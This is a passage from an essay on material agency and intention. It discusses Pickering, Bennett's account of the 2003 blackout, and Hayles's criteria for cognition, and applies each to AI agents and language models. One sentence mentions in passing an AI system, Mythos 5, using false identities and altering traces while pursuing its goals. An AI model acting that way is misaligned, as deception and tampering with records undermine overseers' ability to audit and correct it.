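His main case is the bubble chamber, which the physicist Donald Glaser invented at the University of Michigan. In the early 1950s, physicists wanted more data on "strange particles", which rarely showed up in their cloud chambers, tanks of vapor in which droplets form along the path of a charged particle. Glaser reasoned that a denser material would give the incoming particles more to hit. He tried various liquids and solids that recorded no tracks, and in 1952 he built a working detector, in which bubbles form in a superheated liquid.

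Glaser hoped to use the bubble chamber on cosmic rays, which arrive from space at unpredictable moments, so he needed a trigger to set it off when a particle came through. Every trigger he tried failed, and he concluded that the tracks disappeared before the chamber could expand. He turned to particle accelerators, which deliver particles on schedule, although he had wanted to avoid the "factory environment" around big machines. His next chamber, filled with xenon, also recorded nothing until he added ethylene, as colleagues at Los Alamos had suggested. By 1956 it was in serious use.

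Pickering called each of these failures a *resistance*, a block to reaching a goal, and each response an *accommodation*. He named the back-and-forth between them the *mangle*, after the old device for squeezing water out of laundry. Physicists build and operate a bubble chamber, but they do not decide whether tracks appear in it or what shape the tracks take. Pickering was therefore willing to call the chamber either an agent or a trap for the agency of particles, and didn't think the choice of words mattered. He thought machine tools and gas turbines might be more naturally described as agents themselves.

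But Pickering could not make sense of Glaser's tinkering without mentioning what Glaser was trying to build. People, he wrote, construct "goals that refer to presently nonexistent future states" and then try to bring those states about. Quarks, microbes and machine tools act without such intentions. He saw no reason to suppose that DNA or televisions organize their existence around the future, and he said that he was breaking ANT's symmetry between people and things.

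Pickering treated people and things differently only when it came to intentions. He argued that human goals take shape during the work, just as the powers of a new machine do. People model their goals on things that already exist, as Glaser modeled his detector on the cloud chamber, but the model doesn't determine the goal. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, took Glaser's prototype in a different direction, toward large chambers of liquid hydrogen. Pickering had no general explanation of why a scientist settles on one goal among many, and was content to say that it just happens.

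Goals also change when they meet resistance, as Glaser's did when he gave up on cosmic rays. The agent changed too, from Glaser and one graduate student with $2,000 from his university to a team of nine spending about $50,000 by the time of the xenon chamber.

Some critics thought Pickering had attributed too much agency to things. Schaffer and the historian Steven Shapin told him that agency and intention are inseparable, so he shouldn't speak of material agency at all. He replied that the philosophers Rom Harré and Edward Madden wrote about agency in nature without attributing intentions to it. He also quoted William Whewell, who wrote in 1841 that a piece of work may be done by various agencies, "by men, by horses, by water, by wind, by steam".

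Other scholars wanted to keep the symmetry complete. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore tried to attribute intentions to a catflap, which Pickering found brave and amusing but not very persuasive. As Pickering read him, Law instead denied intentions to people and described them as effects of networks and of the stories that organizations tell. Pickering thought the symmetry could not be complete. He pointed out that only people read scientific texts, even if instruments help to write them.

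### The route planner and the AI agent

Pickering's criterion is that something has intentions if it forms a goal that refers to a state that does not exist yet and then tries to bring that state about. A speed bump does none of this. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a 17 °C room works toward a state that does not exist yet, but a person chose the setting, and the device only compares it with the current reading.

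The journeys that a route planner compares don't exist yet either, but the user sets its goal and the driver pursues it. In a self-driving car, similar software would also help reach the destination. But unlike Glaser when his triggers failed, it wouldn't change its goal. If every road there were closed, it would report that there is no route rather than choose another town.

The shop owner's AI agent comes much closer to Glaser. It sets its own goals along the way, such as reproducing the double charge, and each is a state that doesn't yet exist when the agent starts working toward it. A repair that breaks something else is a resistance in Pickering's sense, and trying a different repair is an accommodation. The agent might even change its goal. If it couldn't find the fault, it might write a program that automatically refunds the second charge, much as Glaser settled for accelerators.

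People often get goals from others, which weakens the objection that an AI's main goal still comes from its owner. At Berkeley, Alvarez made Don Gow his "chief of staff", responsible for coordinating the physicists and engineers and for spending $2.5 million. Nobody would conclude from this that Gow had no intentions. And since Pickering could not say where Glaser's goals came from, he had no basis for insisting that a genuine goal must have a special origin.

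A better objection is that the agent may only write sentences about a future state and may not represent one. Its own explanations can't settle this, so the agent's behavior and internal workings have to be tested. The same doubt applies to Pickering's remark about reading. An AI agent takes in the owner's request, the website's code and any error messages, and what it does next depends on their content. Anyone who denies that this is really reading would have to say what is missing.

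AI agents organize themselves around the future because engineers built them to. Chess programs already did this partly in 1993, when they compared future positions before choosing a move. Pickering could leave such programs aside because they had no part in the history of the bubble chamber. It would be harder to leave AI agents out of a history of today's research.

### Moving the line or redefining intention

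If AI agents represent future states and choose means to reach them, there are two ways to repair Pickering's position. One is to keep his criterion and accept that it no longer separates people from things. Mythos 5 would then meet the criterion, as Glaser does, while the bubble chamber and the speed bump would not. The route planner would be a borderline case.

This option would disturb much of Pickering's theory, because he located resistance where human purposes meet material agency. When an AI agent's repair fails overnight, there is a purpose and an obstacle, but the purpose is partly the agent's own, and no person is there to meet the obstacle. One could replace "people" in the theory with "things that have goals". But "material agency" would then cover both xenon and Mythos 5, which differ on Pickering's criterion in the same way as xenon and Glaser.

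Moving the line would also bring back Collins and Yearley's dilemma, because someone has to decide which machines have goals. AI researchers have the instruments to do that, so a sociologist would have to either take their word or study only their accounts. Pickering's reply was that nobody knows in advance what a new device will do. This is still partly right, since developers learn what a model does by testing it, but it does not help once the tests are done.

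The other option is to keep the distinction between people and things by requiring more for intention. The extra condition might be consciousness, caring about outcomes, or having reasons of the kind that answer Anscombe's question "Why?" Whoever adds a condition must show that people meet it and AI agents don't. For example, Davidson's requirement of language doesn't obviously exclude a system that uses language.

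Added conditions should also help to explain something, and it is hard to see what these would explain in Glaser's case. Pickering described Glaser's intentions from what Glaser tried, what he abandoned and what he later said about it. A historian could describe the shop owner's agent from the same kinds of evidence. Pickering didn't appeal to consciousness to explain how the bubble chamber came about, though consciousness may matter a great deal when people decide whom to blame or protect.

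Moving the line therefore seems the better choice. Pickering drew it because he couldn't understand scientific practice without bringing in intentions. Similarly, Mythos 5's false identities and altered traces look like unrelated events to anyone who doesn't know what it was trying to achieve.

ANT could more easily accommodate a distinction between things that pursue goals and things that don't than one between humans and nonhumans. Lezaun reports that ANT researchers gradually distinguished more carefully between the ways different things act, especially living things, and he argues that a good ANT account should leave room for what is distinctive about each. Researchers would also have to investigate whether something pursues goals, whereas they can tell at a glance whether it is human.

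## Bennett's vibrant matter and the agency of a power grid

Pickering kept intentions for people and held that things can only resist and surprise them. In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett (2010) argues that things also have "trajectories, propensities, or tendencies of their own", and that even a stone has a version of the striving most people associate with living creatures. Her motive is ecological. She suspects that people who see matter as dead find it easier to use it up and throw it away, and she hopes that seeing it as lively will make them more careful.

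### Thing-power and its sources

Bennett defines *thing-power* as "the curious ability of inanimate things to animate, to act, to produce effects". Her first example comes from a June morning in Baltimore, when she noticed a work glove, a mat of oak pollen, a dead rat, a bottle cap and a stick on the grate of a storm drain. The rat repelled her and the litter dismayed her, but the objects also held her attention in a way that their uses and meanings did not seem to explain. She concedes that the real source of this effect could have been her own memories and associations, but suggests that the activity in her head was itself vibrant matter. Even if that is right, it is a claim about brains and leaves open whether the bottle cap did anything.

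Her second example is better. She once served on the jury in an attempted homicide trial, where a small glass vial with a sticky lid became vital to the verdict. Someone had dabbed it on the accused man's hand to pick up traces of gunpowder. The jury might have decided differently without it, so the vial passes Latour's test, and Bennett uses his word *actant* for it.

Bennett took the idea of striving from the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who called it *conatus*. Spinoza held that each thing tries, as far as it can by its own power, to go on existing. He applied this even to a falling stone, which endeavors to continue in its motion. Bennett explains that in a simple body, conatus is just a stubborn tendency to persist, while a complex body has to maintain a certain relation of movement and rest among its parts. Because other bodies keep disturbing that relation,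 the complex body has to keep finding ways to compensate.

The second form sounds a lot like the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, whereas a falling stone does not compensate for anything. Bennett notes this difference but makes little use of it.

Bennett thought the idea of thing-power made matter look too solid and suggested that each thing acts by itself, so she borrowed the *assemblage* from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage is an ad hoc grouping of very different elements that functions even though some of them work against the others. It has no central control, some members have more power than others, and together they can do things that none could do alone. Bennett says her own sentences came from an assemblage that included her memories, intentions, intestinal bacteria and eyeglasses, as well as a plastic keyboard and birdsong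 from the window.

Bennett thinks matter itself has the power to affect other bodies, without a spirit or life force inhabiting it. She also thinks an actant never really acts alone.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

Bennett's main case is the 2003 blackout in North America. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it affected an area with about 50 million people in Ontario and eight American states. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

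The trouble began in northern Ohio, in the territory of a utility called FirstEnergy.

- At 1:31 p.m., a generating unit at Eastlake, on the shore of Lake Erie, shut down.
- From 2:14, FirstEnergy's computers began to fail, and the control room lost the alarm system that should have warned it of trouble.
- Between 3:05 and 3:57, three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines failed because it had let trees grow too close to them.
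- From 3:39, the smaller 138-kilovolt lines in northern Ohio failed too.
- Just before 4:06, another 345-kilovolt line disconnected. The collapse spread into Michigan and beyond, and by 4:12 the northeastern grid had broken into separate electrical islands.

Investigators modeled the grid at 3:05, just before the first of those lines failed. They found that it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible mishaps, including the loss of that line, and concluded that no electrical condition before then had directly caused the blackout. They sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood the system's weaknesses, the company's staff did not realize the system was deteriorating, the company had neglected its trees, and the organizations that oversaw the wider grid gave the company too little help.

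Bennett's account, which first appeared as an article in 2005, relies on the task force's preliminary timeline from September 2003. She calls the grid a "volatile mix" of coal, sweat, electromagnetic fields, computer programs, profit motives, wire, wood and much else, and studies two elements, electricity and federal regulation, more closely.

The connection between them is *reactive power*. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current rise and fall many times a second. When they are in step, they deliver active power, which lights lamps and turns motors. When they are out of step, some of the power is reactive. Reactive power does no useful work itself, but without enough of it the voltage drops. It is also hard to transmit over long distances, so it has to come from nearby.

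Bennett argues that a 1992 law led to a shortage of reactive power that nobody had intended. The law let companies buy electricity in one part of the country and sell it in another. This put heavier loads on long-distance lines, which made them consume more reactive power. But power plants had little reason to produce reactive power, since doing so left them with less electricity to sell.

The final report undercuts that explanation. The task force accepted that reactive power was short but wrote that this was "not a cause in itself", and blamed the way people had managed it. It also ruled out heavy flows across the region as a direct cause. Bennett's remark that investigators still did not know why the cascade stopped also holds up poorly, because the final report has a section on why it did. Most of Québec, for instance, kept its power because it connects to its neighbors through direct-current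 links, which disturbances do not cross as easily.

But the failed alarm system described in the final report is a better example than any Bennett chose, because it changed what a whole control room of operators did without anyone intending it to.

### Efficacy, trajectory and causality

Bennett finds several ideas in the word "agency". One is *efficacy*, the capacity to make something new happen. Traditional accounts trace a new effect back to somebody's intention. Bennett doesn't deny that people have intentions, but she compares an intention to a pebble thrown into a pond, whose ripples soon merge with others. In the blackout, both the trees and the current had efficacy. After several lines south of Lake Erie dropped out, the electricity they had carried reversed direction and took a longer route, counterclockwise from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. Efficacy is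 close to Latour's notion of making a difference, and Bennett borrows his phrase "slight surprise of action" to describe it.

She also divides causality into two kinds. In *efficient* causality, one thing pushes the next, as billiard balls do. In *emergent* causality, a term she takes from the political theorist William Connolly, effects feed back into their causes until the two are hard to separate. The cascade fits emergent causality well. Generating plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage, and each disconnection put more strain on the plants that remained. Twenty generators along Lake Erie shut down within one minute. Bennett cites an analysis that found protection systems involved in 70 percent of blackouts.

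Each device protected one piece of equipment, but together the devices helped bring down the grid. That is a good reason to study assemblages as well as their members, but a weaker reason to speak of agency, since a process can build on itself without agency, as an avalanche does.

The remaining element, *trajectory*, matters most for AI. Bennett uses the word to mean a direction, or a movement away from somewhere, even without a definite destination. She wanted to say that assemblages have a drive without giving them a purpose, and she took as her model the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's account of a kind of promise that keeps people waiting and never comes true. In the blackout, the current had a trajectory. So did America's consumption of electricity, which was growing although no one had chosen growth as a goal.

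Trajectory is a useful word for that sort of drift, but a trajectory is not a goal, as Bennett's example of electricity shows. A current divides among all the paths open to it, with more of it flowing where the impedance is lower. Bennett reports that of one shipment of power from the Pacific Northwest to Utah, 33 percent flowed through Southern California and 30 percent through Arizona. She writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot", and the loop around Lake Erie does look like a driver's detour, but a current does not change its route because a customer is getting too little power.

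If a system has a goal, an observer can say what would count as failure and can expect the system to try something else if its first attempt fails. A trajectory alone doesn't justify either judgment. A boulder rolling downhill has a trajectory, but if it stops against a wall, it hasn't failed at anything.

The blackout involved things that differ in this respect. The current followed physical laws. The protective devices measured something and applied a fixed rule to it, as a thermostat does. FirstEnergy's operators wanted to keep the power on. Industry rules required them to make the grid safe again within thirty minutes of losing the first big line, but they did not. To explain why, we need to know what they were trying to do and what they believed about the state of the grid. The failure of the alarm system, for example, mattered because the operators were relying on it.

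Bennett accepts that different materials have different powers, and that people can form intentions and reflect on them, but she doesn't want these differences arranged in a hierarchy. She writes that "No one really knows what human agency is", so nobody can be sure that things affect the world differently from people. But that uncertainty also undermines any claim that things and people affect it in the same way. We can also tell that the operators had an aim and the current didn't without having a theory of human agency.

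### The case for a little anthropomorphism

Bennett knows that she describes things in language made for people. In *The Force of Things*, the 2004 essay behind the book's first chapter, she even credits them with willfulness. She defends some anthropomorphism as a corrective, because people who look for a human cause behind every event will miss what other things contribute. Someone willing to see a likeness between herself and a thing may also look at it more closely.

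Bennett's best evidence is Charles Darwin's work on earthworms. Darwin watched worms drag leaves into their burrows and thought they did it much as a man would. They usually seized a leaf by its pointed end but adjusted their technique to the circumstances. A worm would dash for its burrow when suddenly exposed to light, but often ignored the light if it was eating or dragging a leaf. Darwin took this as a sign that worms can pay attention, and so have minds.

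This is a strong argument for using anthropomorphism to find things out. Darwin knew from his guess what to look for, and he could have found that he was wrong if the worms had seized every leaf in the same way. Bennett's claims cannot always be tested like this. She says that the grid, by blacking out, revealed the shabby state of public utilities, and that one might even credit it with "a communicative interest", but it is difficult to imagine what a grid could do that would count against this.

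### Consequences, choices and forces

Bennett belongs to new materialism, a movement which, as Serpil Oppermann describes it, holds that matter in every form has agency. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg rejects that claim in the title of his article *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017). He wants to keep the distinctions between things that can feel and things that can't, and between what involves symbols and what doesn't. Hornborg (2021) later groups Bennett with writers who, in various ways, oppose such modern distinctions because they think the distinctions serve Euro-American domination.

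Bennett could reply that the disagreement is partly about words. If Hornborg grants that artifacts have consequences, he grants most of what she means by efficacy. But she prefers the stronger word "agency", and says openly that this is because she thinks it challenges the belief that humans are exceptional more effectively than modest talk of things "participating" in effects. She may be right, but that is a reason for choosing a slogan, and Hornborg can fairly say that it is not evidence that matter acts.

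Hornborg's own distinctions fit the power grid better than they fit AI. The shop owner's AI agent falls on the human side of one distinction, because it works almost entirely with symbols, but perhaps not of the other, because nobody has shown that it feels anything.

In *The Progress of This Storm*, the human ecologist Andreas Malm (2018) maintains that resistance to fossil fuels makes sense only if people have a kind of agency that nothing else has. He can hold this view and still accept that people and power lines are made of the same stuff. *Crossing a twister*, a critical review of his book, describes his position as "substance monist property dualism", roughly one kind of stuff with two kinds of properties. Bennett also thinks that everything is made of one kind of stuff, so she and Malm can agree on that and still disagree about which things act.

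Malm objects that Bennett's account of the blackout hides the people who made the decisions. Dale (2024) reports this objection in *How Vital is Nature?* and extends it with a parody. He explains the 2017 fire that destroyed Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, by listing boisterous oxygen, a quirk in the jet stream that kept the rain away, the unruly wiring of a fridge, and fire doors that "elected" not to close. Each of these might belong in a full history of the fire, but the list leaves out everyone whose choices had made the building dangerous.

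Dale also says that Bennett exonerates the energy companies, which goes too far. Bennett thinks her view weakens blame, but she tells readers to look for selfish intentions and bad energy policy as well as unstable currents. She also mentions understaffed power plants and traders who exploited the grid without maintaining it. She could add that the task force was bound to find people at fault, because it looked for causes among the organizations whose duty was to prepare for trouble.

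Even so, Malm is right about the explanation. FirstEnergy could have chosen to trim the trees, which had no choice about where they grew. Preventing the next blackout requires knowing which contributors had alternatives and could have weighed them. Bennett's list of actants omits this information, although she could add it.

Hayles has a different complaint, that new materialists use the word "force" without defining it. In physics, a force has a definition and a unit. Bennett uses the word for voltage, storms, metals, and whatever gives an assemblage its momentum. A voltage and a profit motive can both push electricity from one state to another, but they work in such different ways that an engineer would deal with the first and a regulator with the second. Bennett has an answer in Spinoza's idea of affect, the capacity of any body for activity and responsiveness. But this definition covers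 every body, so it doesn't help distinguish one kind of force from another.

### From the speed bump to the AI agent

Bennett would find thing-power in a speed bump. It jolts every car that crosses it too fast, whatever the driver intends, and it lasts until traffic wears it down. She would add that the bump doesn't slow drivers by itself, because the effect also depends on tires, suspensions, repair bills and the officials who ordered it.

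A thermostat, together with its boiler and the house, is a good example of Spinoza's complex body. When someone opens a window in January, the system compensates, which a stone never does. The term "trajectory" doesn't capture this ability. A room warming toward 20 °C and a room cooling because its boiler has broken down both have trajectories, but only the first has something in it that responds to the open window.

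Bennett's approach would bring out a route planner's unplanned effects, such as the extra traffic on a quiet street. It would be less helpful for understanding the planner itself. The car takes the ring road when the bridge closes, much as the current went around through Ontario when the lines along Lake Erie disconnected. Both are flows that changed course after a link broke, but the car's detour differs because a program chose it by comparing journeys in advance.

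An AI agent fits the idea of an assemblage very well, as it does ANT, because the model doesn't repair the shop's website by itself. Bennett's defense of anthropomorphism fits less well. She offered it to people who notice too little in the things around them, but an agent that explains itself in fluent English may lead them to see too much. The agent's afternoon of work also has a trajectory, but that term doesn't explain why the agent tries another repair when one breaks something else.

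## Hayles's cognitive assemblages and the line between cognition and mere feedback

Bennett wrote that an electric current sometimes chooses its path. Hayles thinks that trees and computer programs make choices, but that glaciers, tsunamis and rocks don't. Her theory therefore separates nonhumans that make choices from those that don't, a distinction Latour and Bennett did not draw. In her recent work, she puts AI language models in the first group and simple feedback devices in the second.

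### Choosing a valley

Hayles starts *Unthought* by separating cognition from thinking. Thinking is high-level reasoning, often in language, and requires consciousness. Cognition is much more widespread. Punday's review, *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* (2018), gives her definition, on which a cognitive process is one that "interprets information" in a setting that links the information to some meaning.

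Hayles explains interpretation in terms of choice. A system interprets information when it has more than one possible response and the information determines which one it makes. Choosing in this sense doesn't require free will. Hayles counts a tree as choosing when it moves its leaves to catch more sunlight, even though it is following a program in its genes. A glacier, by contrast, cannot choose between a shady valley and a sunny plain.

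"Meaning" is harder to define. In a conversation with the media theorist Tony Sampson, *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson, 2018), Hayles adopts the philosopher John Dewey's view that the meaning of an action lies in its consequences. The most important consequence for living things is survival, and for computers it is whether they fulfill the purposes people designed them for. Hayles (2019), in *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, gives the example of a tree that withdraws its sap and drops its leaves as autumn cools. The cold means something to the tree because it reliably comes before winter, and trees that respond early do better. A glacier also responds to temperature, by growing or melting, but it has nothing at stake.

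Hayles calls anything capable of cognition a *cognizer*. For her, people, all other living things and many technical systems are cognizers, while material processes and inanimate objects are noncognizers. Cognizers also differ in degree. *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2019) describes plants as minimally cognitive and humans as very sophisticated, and places computers along a similar range, from simple programs to complex networked systems. Her notion of agency is therefore not flat, because it separates cognizers from noncognizers and allows for degrees among cognizers.

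According to Sampson, in *Nonconscious Affect*, Hayles calls cognizers "actors", whereas stones and hurricanes are at most "agents" that cognizers can harness. The summary of Hayles's *Ethics for cognitive assemblages* (2022) also uses both words, describing agency as distributed among "many actors and agents". So she doesn't deny that a hurricane has agency, but she treats it as a lesser kind. Her vocabulary can be confusing because it makes an AI agent an actor and a speed bump an agent, while Latour used "actor" far more broadly and philosophers usually use "agent" more narrowly.

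### Drones and trading programs

Much human cognition happens without consciousness. Hayles, in her essay in *Modes of Cognition*, cites research suggesting that people take about half a second to become conscious of a sensation, while other brain processes respond within a fifth of a second. In one experiment, people looked at noisy images with subtle patterns. They couldn't say what the patterns were, but their response times showed that they had learned to anticipate them. People also avoid stepping on snakes faster than they could consciously react.

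Hayles calls this *nonconscious cognition*. The unconscious of psychoanalysis communicates with consciousness in various ways, but introspection cannot reach nonconscious cognition at all, according to *Cognition Everywhere* (Hayles, 2014). Nonconscious cognition keeps consciousness, which is slow and can handle only a little at a time, from being swamped by information.

Hayles thinks computers resemble this part of the mind more than they resemble conscious reasoning. They too find patterns and draw inferences quickly, and they spare people from having to process streams of data too large for any brain. If she is right, a machine's lack of consciousness is a poor reason to deny that it interprets anything, because people also interpret a great deal without consciousness. This removes an objection but doesn't show that any particular machine interprets anything.

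A *cognitive assemblage* is a shifting collection of people and technical systems through which information, interpretations and meanings circulate. It also depends on energy and materials, but the cognizers direct these and give the assemblage its flexibility. Hayles (2016), in *Cognitive Assemblages*, treats cognition as what the parts share and what connects them. Bennett's assemblages don't require cognition and can include anything that affects anything else.

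One of Hayles's main examples is a military drone with a remote pilot. The pilot steers, the drone makes many adjustments by itself, and commanders, lawyers and presidential staff may all have a say in what it does. If the camera shows a truck, software may mark it as a vehicle, the pilot may report it as a possible target, and a lawyer may decide that the rules forbid a strike. Each interprets what the last one passed on, and any of them can be wrong.

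Punday's example of the drone's own cognition is how it controls its fans to stay level. This is a weak example, because a drone can level itself by measuring its tilt and correcting it, much as a thermostat does with temperature. Software that picks out vehicles in a camera image is a better example.

In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell financial assets within milliseconds. If each decision takes a program five milliseconds, it can make a hundred decisions in the half second a trader needs to become conscious of the first. People write the programs and set their limits, but they can't intervene in individual trades. Hayles calls what happens in this gap "punctuated agency". The programs also react to one another, so the market can behave like a swarm, in ways that no trader intended.

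Hayles doubted that regulation could solve the resulting problems, because finance had become so entangled with these programs. Punday finds this too pessimistic. He points out that Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton both proposed a tax on high-frequency trading in 2016, which would have reduced it. A tax works because people can change which trades are profitable without matching the programs' speed.

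Hayles counts electrical grids among cognitive assemblages. Unlike Bennett's list of actants in the 2003 blackout, her approach separates those that interpret from those that only have effects. The trees and the current interpreted nothing. FirstEnergy's operators and computers were supposed to interpret the state of the grid for one another, but that exchange broke down when the alarm system failed.

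### Five criteria that exclude the thermostat

The phrase "interprets information" could describe almost any device with a sensor, so in *Modes of Cognition* Hayles made her definition more precise by listing five things an organism's behavior must show to count as cognitive.

- **Sensing:** the organism receives information from its environment.
- **Interpreting:** it selects among options in processing that information, so it can make mistakes.
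- **Responding flexibly:** its response is not automatic and can vary with the situation.
- **Anticipating:** it prepares for something that has not happened yet.
- **Learning:** it changes its behavior as a result of experience.

Some behavior that looks automatic is flexible. In Costa Rica, the biologist Karen Warkentin noticed that a few tree frog embryos hatched when she bumped into a clutch of eggs. She and her colleagues then put eggs in cages with snakes and found that the embryos could hatch early when attacked. Some burst out of eggs that were already in a snake's mouth.

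Even plants may learn. The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves when something disturbs it. Monica Gagliano and her colleagues dropped potted plants repeatedly until they stopped folding. Plants in dim light, which most need whatever light they get, learned faster. They still ignored the drop after a month without disturbance. Gagliano's report that pea seedlings could learn to associate moving air from a fan with light is less secure, because another researcher could not reproduce it. Her team replied that he had used different lighting.

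Hayles wanted her criteria to exclude inflexible adaptations and also homeostatic mechanisms, which keep some quantity steady through automatic feedback alone. The standard example, a thermostat, senses the temperature and perhaps interprets it, since it has two possible responses and will give the wrong one if a lamp warms its sensor. But it always applies the same rule, and it doesn't prepare for a cold night or learn from past winters. Rosenblueth and colleagues had treated feedback as the basis of purpose, but Hayles doesn't consider feedback alone enough for cognition.

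Hayles had earlier applied looser criteria to machines. In her conversation with Sampson, she based meaning in computers on the "if/else" command, which makes a program do one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. She said such decisions anticipate consequences and so create meaning for the system, but a thermostat also follows an if/else rule. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, she even credited a short program by the poet Nick Montfort with beliefs, desires and intentions. The program, *Taroko Gorge*, writes endless verse by filling slots with words chosen at random from lists. Hayles suggests that it believes the screen will respond to its commands and desires to carry out its functions. The program does not learn or prepare for anything, so it would fail the later criteria, which are a clear improvement.

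### Frogs without brains

Hayles tested the criteria on an experiment that the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger carried out in 1853. He removed the brains of several frogs and put paper soaked in acetic acid on their bellies. Each frog moved a leg to the spot and tried to wipe the acid away. When Pflüger cut off that leg, the frog used the other one.

Hayles concludes that the frogs' behavior was not cognitive. They detected the acid and in a sense interpreted it, but their response was automatic and showed no anticipation or learning. She adds that although frogs evolved to think with their brains, brains aren't necessary for cognition, since plants evolved to manage without them.

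Her verdict is less obvious when the frog loses one leg and uses the other to bring about the same outcome, because this behavior looks goal-directed. Hayles could answer that the frog had two fixed reflexes, and that the acid triggered the second when the first failed to remove it. That may be right, but then she has to explain how much a response must vary to count as flexible, and her criteria don't include a measure. They also don't cover whether behavior keeps serving one outcome, which is the most striking thing about the frogs.

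### ChatGPT reads Henry James

Hayles developed the five criteria for living things and then applied them to large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in a huge body of writing. She thinks they meet all five if the "sensing" criterion is modified. In her account, a model senses a conceptual environment, made of the representations it has built from billions of human-written texts. It cannot sense the building full of servers that it runs on.

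In her view, the other four follow more easily. A model interprets text through networks of correlations, such as "cat" relating to "kitten" as "adult" relates to "child". Its answers vary with context, and even when someone repeats a question. It can anticipate how people will react, for instance when someone leaves their glasses behind and a friend moves them. It has also plainly learned to use language.

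Changing what "sensing" means makes the test much easier to pass. An embryo senses a snake that is attacking it now, but the training texts are not present when a model answers a question. The user's question would be a better candidate for what the model senses. The case for flexibility also needs care, because an answer that varies at random has not adjusted to anything. Hayles's own account suggests that learning is doubtful too. She writes that after training, a model can remember only the text of the current session, and loses even that when the session ends. On this account, the model learned a great deal in training and then stopped, whereas the sensitive plant went on learning.

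In October 2024, Hayles asked ChatGPT 3.5 about Henry James's story *The Figure in the Carpet* (1896). A young critic in the story learns that a novelist's books contain a hidden design but never discovers what it is. Scholars still disagree about what the story means, so there was no standard answer for ChatGPT to repeat. In one session it called the critic by the novelist's name and said the novelist was unnamed. But when she asked what the story reveals about the human sense of self, it gave four points, including the critic's dependence on other people's opinions. She would have given a student an A for that answer.

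Hayles presents these answers as evidence against the computational linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" whose words have only the meaning that readers project onto them. Hayles replies that words also get meaning from their relations to other words, or dictionaries would be useless. She adds that no system could write a proof or working code from next-word probabilities alone, because those tasks require correlation and inference. But a model may need to make inferences to predict the next word of a proof well, so prediction and inference may not be alternatives. The trials show skill in discussing a story, but they are weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT learns or anticipates as an organism does.

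Hayles also wrote that language models lacked bodily experience, desires, preferences and long-term memory, and that they had a model of language but none of the world. Part of this has changed with AI agents. When the shop owner's agent runs a command and gets an error message, it receives information about something that exists now and that can prove it wrong. This is much closer to ordinary sensing. An agent can also save notes in a file and read them in a later session, which makes up for some of the missing memory. The long tasks that METR tested require an agent to keep reacting to results that it couldn't have learned in training.

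It is harder to say whether agents have acquired desires. The shop owner's agent works toward one outcome all afternoon, which ChatGPT 3.5 did not do when it answered questions about Henry James. But this change would not affect whether a system meets Hayles's criteria, because having a goal isn't one of them.

### The planner and the sunflower

The five criteria separate a thermostat from a route planner. When the bridge closes, the planner receives this information, works out a different route and predicts how long it will take. Learning is the only criterion in doubt, because it depends on whether the planner updates its table of travel times from actual journeys or keeps the table fixed.

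A sunflower follows the sun across the sky, staying within 15 degrees of it. Hayles reports the philosopher Paco Calvo's finding that a young sunflower turned around at night adjusts to its new position within a few days. The Cornish mallow turns its leaves before dawn toward where the sun will rise, and keeps doing so for several days without sunlight. Calvo suggests that such plants might have an internal model of what the sun will do. A daily clock reset by light might also explain this behavior, including why the sunflower takes days to adjust.

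Even if Calvo is right, the sunflower, unlike the planner, doesn't use its model to compare courses of action. Hayles's idea of choice covers both, because a system can select a response by following a rule or by comparing predicted results. So both count as cognitive by her criteria, unless the planner's travel times are fixed, in which case only the sunflower does.

Hayles once used a test that came closer to goals. In *Cognition Everywhere*, she wrote that nonconscious cognitive systems have an "intention toward" something, which the underlying material processes lack. Each termite in a colony follows simple rules, for example, but the mound they build serves to protect the colony. Her later five criteria don't include this idea, but she did not give it up altogether. She told Sampson that plants intend to survive and reproduce, and that the dictation program Dragon Dictate intends to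 produce text that matches what its user says.

But in these examples, an intention is what something evolved or was designed to do. Latour similarly treated functions and goals as the same thing. Every organism and every program has an intention in this sense, so intention can't distinguish one cognizer from another. Dragon Dictate improves because its user repeats words and types corrections, and nothing in Hayles's description suggests that it looks for another method when one fails.

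Adding goals to the list wouldn't be enough, because a heating system with a thermostat already has a goal in the early cyberneticians' thin sense. To separate the planner from both the thermostat and the sunflower, the criteria would also have to include comparing possible actions by their predicted results. Formal tests of goal-directedness are attempts to make such criteria precise.

### Objections from both sides

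Some of Hayles's critics think she excludes too much from cognition. Sampson suggested to her that a storm makes a kind of unintentional decision when the temperature of the sea changes its direction. In *Nonconscious Affect*, he later argued that her division between cognizers and everything else makes matter "inert and deadened". Hayles complains that the new materialists use "force" vaguely, but Sampson finds her own talk of information rising through "levels" just as vague.

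In their conversation, Hayles answered that rocks don't make choices or interpret anything. Engineers can explain what a nonliving thing does by adding up the forces on it, without mentioning choice. She accepted that the boundary between living and nonliving things is permeable, but thought that Sampson's approach hid the flexibility of living things. His approach relies on *affect*, the capacity of bodies to influence one another, which he links closely to feeling. She objected that this leaves little room for computers, which have no emotions but do much of the work modern life depends on.

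"Deadened" is too strong a word, since a hurricane that can't choose can still flatten a town. But Hayles's argument about forces also needs some repair. In principle, a physicist could explain a trading program in the same way, by following the voltages in the computer, and might predict it more accurately than they could predict a glacier. But this explanation would leave out the fact that the same program would have sold the same shares on a computer with different circuits, because the sale depended on the price. An explanation of a glacier that covers all the forces has no similar gap.

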